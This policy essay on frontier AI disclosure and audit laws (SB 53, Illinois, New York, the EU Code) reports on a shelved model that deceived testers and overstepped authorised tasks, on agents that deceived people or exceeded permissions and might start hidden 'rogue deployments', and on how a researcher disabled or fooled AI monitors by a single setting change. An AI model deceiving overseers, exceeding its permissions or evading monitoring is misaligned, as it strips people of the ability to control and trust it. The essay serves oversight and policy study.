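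OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test of these rules because it was close to release. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

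SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report on the model, because OpenAI never deployed it. Giving outside testers access would not have changed that, since the law's definition of deployment excludes access for evaluation. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is also not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. In Europe, the Code requires a model report by the time a model goes on the market, and OpenAI did not put this model on the market.

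OpenAI may still have owed California a confidential summary. If its staff had used GPT-6.1 Astra for their own work and the company had assessed the catastrophic risk of that use, a summary was due on its regular schedule. If they had only tested the model, the duty depends on whether testing counts as internal use, which SB 53 does not define. OpenAI could also still use the model internally after cancelling the release, and the public could not tell from the cancellation whether it was doing so.

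OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. SB 53 requires a report on that model but doesn't require OpenAI to explain how it differs from the one that failed. If a developer finds that a model deceives people, trains it further and then gets better results, the new version may deceive people less, or, like the model in Google's training error, it may have learned to hide the behaviour from the tests. Readers who don't know about the earlier failure have no reason to ask which of these happened.

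A short public notice would help with this and reveal little about how the model works. Within perhaps 30 days of cancelling a release on safety grounds, a large developer would state which kind of test the model failed, whether staff still use it and for what, and whether any later model derives from it. When the developer released a derived model, it would explain what it had changed and how it had checked that the failure was gone.

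## Whether developers' own reports can be relied on

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint covers GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI published a safety framework with four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project says OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in every category, then released these three models without assigning them any tiers.

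OpenAI replied that it is "confident" it complies with the law. It said its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages severe risks, and the May document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level.

### What OpenAI had promised

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and to summarise, in its report on each model, the catastrophic risk assessments it made under that framework.

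OpenAI's reply does not settle the complaint, because OpenAI identifies the May document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under the California law. But the promise in it is looser than the complaint suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation and called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It also said it would publish "details" of its assessments at launch, which is not quite a promise to publish the tiers. However, it wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a remaining risk, which would be hard to do without assigning them.

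Some of the missing tiers matter more than others. The top cyber tier closely resembles the "critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader can guess where Astra belongs. Harmful manipulation is a risk under the European Code but not one of SB 53's catastrophic risks.

The serious omission is loss of control, the risk that a model will evade its developer's control. SB 53 covers this risk, but the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of it. It would also be important for readers to know the model's tier. A model in OpenAI's second tier can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control.

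Outsiders cannot tell from the published reports whether OpenAI assessed this risk. If it did and published no summary, it may have broken the duty to report. If it did not, it may have broken the duty to follow its framework, unless the words "where appropriate and practicable" allowed it to skip the assessment.

No California authority appears to have ruled on the complaint. The closest official response is the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), which concerns the Hugging Face break-in but also says the state is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. In its November lawsuit, the Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of not following its own internal policies, but sued under older laws.

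The dispute was the second of its kind that year. In February the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. Gallagher points out in a Midas Project essay, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability.

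### How firm the frameworks are

Loose wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have improved a good deal without developing new practices.

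All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to keep discretion over important decisions. Some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

The scores are low partly because the study measures companies against aviation, which has had decades to develop its methods. The study also judges companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful one with a thin framework. But the wording matters a great deal for enforcement, because a prosecutor has to show that a company broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation under SB 53 "remains legally unclear".

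### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 has a general ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also forbids a large developer to mislead people about its compliance with its own framework.

Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Alder, reports that the model completed 31 of 50 hacking exercises when staff had counted 44. That is a false statement. If instead the marking program missed 13 successes and nobody noticed, the act's good-faith exemption would probably protect the developer, but a regulator relying on the report would underestimate Alder's hacking ability by the same amount.

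The deterrent also depends on the chance of discovery. If a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that somebody will expose a false figure, the expected fine is at most $100,000, a tenth of the maximum. Losing customers and staff and facing other lawsuits could cost the developer much more than the fine, but those losses also depend on somebody discovering the lie.

### Employees who report concerns

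In the first Alder example, the staff who counted 44 are the people most likely to expose the false figure. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

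The act protects only employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across the true figure might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Illinois will have similar rules, including an anonymous reporting channel at large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives their starting date as January 1, 2027.

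Whistleblowers can reveal things that an outsider might never find, such as a test that managers decided to leave out. They also know which documents would prove it. But they need to know about the problem, recognise that it matters and be willing to risk their careers. In the second example, the marking program was faulty but nobody was hiding the fault, so there was no secret for a whistleblower to reveal.

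### Yearly audits in Illinois

An auditor can look for mistakes as well as lies in a developer's reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The European Code also calls for outside experts, but mainly to evaluate models rather than audit the company.

The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, set out the main rules:

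- **Who may audit.** The developer hires an independent third party with demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- **What the auditor examines.** The audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls.
- **What the report contains.** The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.
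- **Who sees it.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The auditor's access is less clear. LegiScan's summary of the act mentions access requirements but does not describe them, and Levi and colleagues list none. An auditor who reads only the documents a developer selects could miss what they would find with access to test logs and staff.

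If such an audit examined the Midas Project's complaint, the auditor could use OpenAI's internal records to establish whether the company had assessed Astra for loss of control and what tier, if any, it had assigned. The auditor would still have to decide whether "where appropriate and practicable" allowed OpenAI to skip the assessment, and could reasonably decide either way.

### How much assurance an audit gives

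In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance to show readers how far to trust an audit. Each higher level gives auditors more access and requires them to take less on trust. Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the proposal, but they openly say what lower-level audits would miss.

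| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; deeper access to models, internal records and staff | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
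| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

If Alder's developer ran eight tests and published only the five with reassuring results, a level 1 auditor would probably not notice the omission, because auditors at that level largely accept what the company tells them. A level 2 auditor would have a good chance of finding the other three in the records. If the developer had deleted those records, it might take a level 3 audit to discover the missing tests.

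Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for frontier AI generally and level 2 audits soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of that year and thought the top two levels might be possible during 2027 with enough investment. Their rough cost estimates start at $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit.

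A clean audit at level 1 or 2 is therefore some evidence that a developer has been reasonably careful, but little evidence against fraud. Illinois does not specify a level. If auditors don't state how much access they had, readers could easily mistake a few weeks of checking documents for a thorough investigation.

### Evaluators with inside access

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examines several companies' internal use of AI rather than a single model at release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that the companies also let METR publish without their approval.

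METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running inside a company without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

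It also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish them. It identified no cases outside artificial tests in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

Anthropic gave METR the closest access. In March a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company testing the systems that monitor its AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought this would still be very hard for the models of the time because monitors could read a model's reasoning. It thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes.

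Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws, in which changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity and make it much less likely to be monitored. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR found another bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. Anthropic had not known about several of these weaknesses, so it could have written an honest report that overstated how well its monitoring worked.

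Tests run in good faith can also mislead developers. Charnock and colleagues cite a model called "Hacker-Opus". Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it, but it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Outside reviewers can also find weaknesses in a developer's reasoning. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR doubted that a staff survey could give well-calibrated answers and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The updated review takes account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response, so the review seems to have improved Anthropic's report.

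### Access terms and redactions

Inside access does not let outside investigators check everything. When METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI agreed to two days on site, then extended the visit to six so that the investigators could clarify questions and address limits in their earlier drafts.

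OpenAI had the right to redact any private information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, but the investigators could explain how much the redactions mattered. The Frontier Risk Report is less clear about its omissions. It leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers know that something is missing but not always where.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make them look bad, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. If a company failed to deal with a serious problem, the evaluators could take it to the board and, as the system matured, to a government body.

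Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits on redactions and committed the company to hosting evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised outsiders employee-like access. These promises are voluntary, and their effect will depend on the terms of the agreements. For example, an exit clause could let the developer block publication, and the public might then learn only that a review had taken place.

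### Independence, staffing and standards

An auditor that wants a developer to rehire it has a reason to be lenient. In Illinois, the developer will choose its auditor. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, says in its summary of the act that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, but an auditor that owns no shares may still depend on the fee. Evaluators that take no fee can have a similar problem. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that lost this access after a harsh report would find it harder to evaluate that company's models again.

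Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on the result. They also suggest waiting periods before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, as the United States requires of certain senior bank examiners. Brundage and colleagues go further for level 3 audits, which they would require someone other than the audited company to fund.

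California's AB 1, introduced on December 7, would partly address the problem by having the state assign evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations. Assigned evaluators would have less reason to please the developer, although they might still hope to work for it one day.

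Finding enough auditors may be harder. If ten large developers each need a level 2 audit every year, and each audit takes five specialists four months, the work would occupy only about 17 people full time. But these people must understand frontier models, security and company governance, and many of those who do have recently worked for a developer. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with such a connection. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting them subcontract specialised work, and both groups expect the field to grow with demand. Until then, more auditing may leave specialists less time to test models before release.

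A more basic difficulty is that there is no settled standard for judging developers. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those can guide how an auditor gathers evidence, but they don't set how much catastrophic risk is acceptable or what a loss-of-control assessment should include. If auditors judge a company only against its own framework, it can pass by promising little.

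Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already shown how this could happen. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. She says the legal document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. A similar concern applies to OpenAI's two frameworks.

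Gallagher proposes a model based on American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable body to oversee the auditors. Official standards could go out of date as quickly as detailed statutes, and Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of prescriptions arguably a strength.

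Auditors could start work without a complete standard if lawmakers required developers to make promises that auditors can check. OpenAI, for instance, could promise to assign a loss-of-control tier to every model it releases and to publish the tier and the reasons for it on release day. An auditor could check whether OpenAI had kept that promise even if experts still disagreed about where the tiers should begin.

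## What disclosure costs and what it can give away

The paperwork required by the state laws would probably cost a large frontier developer well under 1 percent of its revenue, although nobody has measured it. Opponents also say that disclosure rules delay releases, help attackers, expose trade secrets and violate companies' right not to speak. Those objections depend much more than the one about cost on what companies must disclose and to whom.

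### Money and staff time

California's official estimate for SB 53 covers only the state's own costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Legislators later dropped the bill's audits and gave the incident reports to another agency, so the estimate is for an earlier version of the bill. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a heavier form of regulation, a proposed commission to oversee frontier AI companies, would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year.

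There appears to be no official estimate of what developers will spend to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU Code. The closest official figure is for a proposed federal rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule would have required developers to report on their development work, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous capabilities, including the results. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, an average of 333 hours each if there were 15. Trade groups replied that this was much too low. One executive estimated $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, though the executive's firm handles cryptocurrency payments.

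In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate the hours needed to comply with the RAISE Act, based on the text of the bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. That version of the bill still included independent audits, so complying with the current law should take less work.

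Rinehart's earlier article quotes an hourly wage of $100.61 for lawyers. At that rate, the highest estimate comes to

2,810 × $100.61 ≈ $283,000,

or 0.06 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a company a large developer. At $395 an hour, the highest contractor's rate in the article, it would be $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent.

These estimates are rough, and official ones can be just as inaccurate. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, who found that one agency had underestimated the cost of its paperwork by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated the time by more than 12 million hours. But even if the true cost were ten times the $283,000 estimate, it would still be less than 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the group.

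European estimates vary more because they measure different things. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a general-purpose model, under the strictest draft then in negotiation. The group used this result to argue for tougher rules, and the analysis predates the Code. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites figures of up to 17 percent of an AI system's cost and as much as €400,000. The first figure comes from a 2021 study, which predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the second applies only to some types of AI system. Neither is an estimate of the cost of reporting on a frontier model.

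The added cost should also be lower than the total cost, at least for companies that already publish. Anthropic said in a letter, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), that SB 53 "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already follow. A developer that has never written a safety framework would have more to do. Illinois's yearly audit will also add to the cost.

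A reporting mistake could cost a developer more than the reporting itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a developer could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct one. SB 53 ties the fine to the severity of the violation but includes no such grace period. Adding one for late or incomplete forms would concede little, but it would make less sense for unreported incidents, because that deadline is meant to get them reported quickly.

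Nobody has published a cost estimate for the quarterly summaries on internal use. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a routine. Regulators could get better figures by asking each large developer to log the hours it spends only because of the law, separately from the time spent on tests it would have run anyway. So few companies are in scope that regulators could ask all of them rather than a sample.

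### Whether reporting delays releases

A developer might hold back a model from a market with demanding rules, which could hurt its customers there more than the paperwork burdens the developer. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, is the best evidence on how often this happens. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to find the most likely reason for each delay.

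Eleven percent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7 percent. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26 percent for the EU and 15 percent for the UK. These percentages combine short delays with models that never arrived, so they do not show how long Europeans typically waited. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model in the world, but European programmers could build on the model as soon as American ones could. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model.

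GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of delay in 56 of 68 cases and gives other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, for nine. Co-author John Lidiard told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk of regulatory barriers causing delays".

However, the rules responsible were mostly about data protection, especially limits on training models with personal data. Those rules restrict how a company may use people's information, whereas a disclosure law requires it to describe a model it has already built. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

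That finding doesn't yet show that the AI Act won't lead companies to delay or withhold models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. Still, the early signs are reassuring. In the first five months of 2026, with the European duties and SB 53 both in effect, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK. They did limit some models to selected users, and GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now restrict Europeans' access more than European regulation does.

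Extending GovAI's dataset through 2027 could show whether delays rise again now that the Commission can impose fines. It could not show whether SB 53 slows releases, because the dataset measures delays from the American release date. To find that out, researchers would need developers' internal schedules, which could show how often developers held back a finished model because its report was not ready.

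### Detail that could help an attacker

Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon produces information that a weapon-maker might want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* distinguishes two dangers. A report might contain harmful knowledge (an information hazard), or it might draw attackers' attention to a method they had not considered (an attention hazard). The Forum therefore sorts the information into three tiers with different readers. In the examples below, the developer of the invented model Alder has tested whether it can help someone rescue a failed virology experiment.

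| Tier | Readers | What belongs in it | Invented example for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, general method, models tested, main results, limitations | Alder answered 60 percent of the questions correctly; the report prints one with the virus's name removed |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, ways of enhancing the model | The attack that the testers had in mind, step by step, and the extra training that raised the score to 75 percent |
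| 3. Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, sometimes including government | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets | A form of words that gets Alder past its refusals |

The disclosure tier can depend on the test result. The name of the tested model is normally public, but the Forum would withhold it if the test exposed a weakness that could seriously increase the risk of an attack. A weakness can be disclosed to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

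Safety and comparability conflict in the second tier. Under the STREAM reporting standard, developers should describe their elicitation publicly. The Forum keeps the details within trusted networks, although it says many experts disagree. It suggests that developers could publish how many hours they spent improving the model's performance, or general facts such as whether the model had tools. Readers would then know that a score of 60 percent came from little effort, without learning how to reach 75 percent.

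Some experts quoted by the Forum also want developers to disclose more when they say a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim. When a model crosses a danger threshold, a developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible for each report, but the public would learn least about the most dangerous models, and attackers might infer from a sudden drop in detail which model to try.

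The Forum's members are AI companies with commercial reasons to favour secrecy, and its brief gives no case in which a published evaluation helped an attacker. The size of the hazard is therefore a matter of judgement. But even these cautious tiers would allow more disclosure than developers have sometimes offered. The Forum puts a redacted sample question in the public tier, yet the STREAM study found none in the 2025 reports it examined from three Forum members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

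The risk of revealing hazardous detail is therefore a weak objection to SB 53, which requires only summaries in the public report. It is a stronger reason to send full methods to a regulator, as under the EU Code, as long as the regulator can keep them safe.

### Trade secrets and redactions

SB 53 lets developers make redactions that are necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify these redactions, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

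How much a reader can infer depends on the wording. Alder's developer might write:

> We gave Alder [redacted: names of two commercial hacking tools; cybersecurity] and four hours per exercise.

The reader knows that Alder had help and that anyone might be able to buy it. The developer might instead write only that it "removed some details of testing to protect trade secrets". The reader then could not tell whether the missing details were a supplier's name or three failed tests. SB 53 does not clearly rule out this vaguer statement.

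The outside reviews of 2026 differed in the same way. The Hugging Face investigators could say how much OpenAI's redactions mattered, but METR's Frontier Risk Report did not mark every gap.

Because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, a developer can also leave an awkward detail out of the summary instead of redacting it, and then it has no redaction to explain. This weakens both the trade-secret objection to the law and the protection that the redaction rule gives readers.

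The same trade groups argued that the law should exempt confidential information instead of making developers justify each redaction. Under that rule, readers would not know that something was missing. An earlier draft would have made the assessments of internal use public, but legislators addressed one of the industry's concerns by requiring confidential summaries for the state instead. The groups then warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries, which is a reasonable worry about any office that holds several rival companies' secrets.

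To find out whether developers redact too much, someone would have to compare the published texts with the unredacted originals, which developers must keep for five years. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so the attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers. An auditor could make the comparison more routinely by reading every original and stating whether any redaction changes the conclusions.

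### Compelled speech

How far the First Amendment protects developers from having to disclose information depends on which of three tests a court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that dictates what somebody must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can.
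- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, which takes its name from a Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

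States would like to defend disclosure laws under the last test, but courts have been narrowing it. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices in crisis pregnancy centres because it considered abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate subjects such as hate speech. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's finding that the reports forced each company to reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues". California later agreed to a permanent ban on enforcing key parts of the law, according to AEI (2025).

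Two other lines of cases are more relevant to catastrophic risk. The Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, because it required them "to opine on" those risks. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

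California can fairly reply that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and report its own conclusions, which may be that the risk is negligible. A warning label would instead make the developer repeat the state's opinion that its model is dangerous. The court in the social media case suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. But SB 53 also requires large developers to write a policy on catastrophic risk, and the state defines that risk.

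The first real test concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment and due process and takes the company's property without compensation. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because the summaries inform people who might buy or use the models (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

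California's victory was narrow. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test, said it was too early to decide whether the law demands more than necessary, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. On appeal, California argued that transparency serves "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

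Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgements and to tie those facts to the product. Requirements to disclose the number of exercises in a test, the tools the model had and the attempts it made are easy to defend by that standard, and readers need these facts to compare two models. A law that required them might therefore be more useful and safer in court than one that required a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. Under intermediate scrutiny, however, each extra item gives a challenger another requirement to attack as unnecessary.

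The Ninth Circuit's decision will bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois. The case is about training data, so the decision may also leave open whether a developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk counts as a fact or an opinion.

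## Whether one report can serve several jurisdictions

A large developer can publish one model report that satisfies California, New York and Illinois, but the European Union requires a much longer document, which the public may never see. The developer can shorten the European report for the three states, but a report containing only what the states require would not satisfy the European Union.

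All three states make it easy to use one report for all of them, because a developer complies if it includes the required items in a larger document, such as a system card. Davis Wright Tremaine sees "the emergence of a common state-level regulatory model" in the Illinois act.

### One release, field by field

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU Code releases a hypothetical model, Alder, in Europe, California, New York and Illinois on March 1, 2027. The table shows the developer's disclosure duties, based on the Code's safety chapter from the European Commission (2025) and the state statutes in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the text from the Illinois General Assembly. The table lists Illinois's model reports as due from 2027, an assumption based on what the statute's wording suggests, although McDermott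 gives 2028.

| Field | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website and contact | Public | Public | No matching field in the model report |
| Release date, languages, kinds of output | Public | Public | Release date and kinds of output on a separate documentation form |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Public | Public | On the documentation form; expected uses also in the model report |
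| Risk assessments and results | Public summary | Public summary, machine-readable | All relevant results, to the AI Office |
| Role of outside evaluators | Public summary | Public summary, machine-readable | Their available reports, or the reasons for having none, to the AI Office |
| Other steps under the safety framework | Public summary | Public summary, machine-readable | All safeguards and their limitations, to the AI Office |
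| Test methods and sample outputs | Not required | Not required | To the AI Office |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | Not required | Not required | To the AI Office |
| Plans for the next six months | Not required | Not required | To the AI Office |
| Internal use | Separate confidential risk summary, normally quarterly | Separate confidential risk summary, normally quarterly | Described in the model report |
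| Redactions | Allowed, with an explanation | Allowed, with an explanation | Only if national security law requires them |
| New version due | On release of a substantially modified model | On release of a substantially modified model | When the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and normally every six months for the most capable models |

Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, describe the chapter's documentation form as an easy way to compile the required information. The AI Office sees the form only on request.

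The six-month plans have no American counterpart. The developer must describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model further, how the capabilities of later versions may differ, and what new safeguards it will add. A regulator could use this information to prepare for the next model, but a competitor could too, so there is good reason to keep it confidential.

### The mismatches that matter most

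The public and confidential versions could give different impressions of the same model. Alder's developer might publish that the model completed 31 of 50 hacking exercises and tell the AI Office that it completed 44 with better tools. The AI Office could compare the two, because the American summary is on the developer's website. California's attorney general could sue if the public summary was misleading, but would have no automatic access to the European report. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but it appears to have no such arrangement with an American state.

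The European copy might also have gaps. The Code allows redactions required by any national security law that binds the signatory, so the US government could limit what American companies show the AI Office. In June 2026 it barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That order did not cover reports about the models.

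Updates would soon make the documents differ. Suppose in June the developer gives Alder new hacking tools and more computing power for each task but does not retrain it. The Code lists both as changes that can require an update. If they materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, the developer must reassess the model and finish the new report before it offers the changes to customers. It must send the report to the AI Office within five business days of approval, with a version number and a list of what changed and why. The next routine update would be due in December.

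In the states, the developer would have to publish a new report only if the June changes were a substantial modification under its own safety framework. By the end of 2027, the AI Office could have three versions of Alder's report while the public still had only the March version.

The reports may also be due on different days. Early access for selected American customers in January would probably have made the state reports due then, but not the European one.

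Internal-use summaries are easier to share across states. A developer that files every three months with all three states makes 12 filings a year, but it could send the same four documents to each office because the laws barely specify the contents. The schedules could still diverge, because a developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but New York's office must agree to it.

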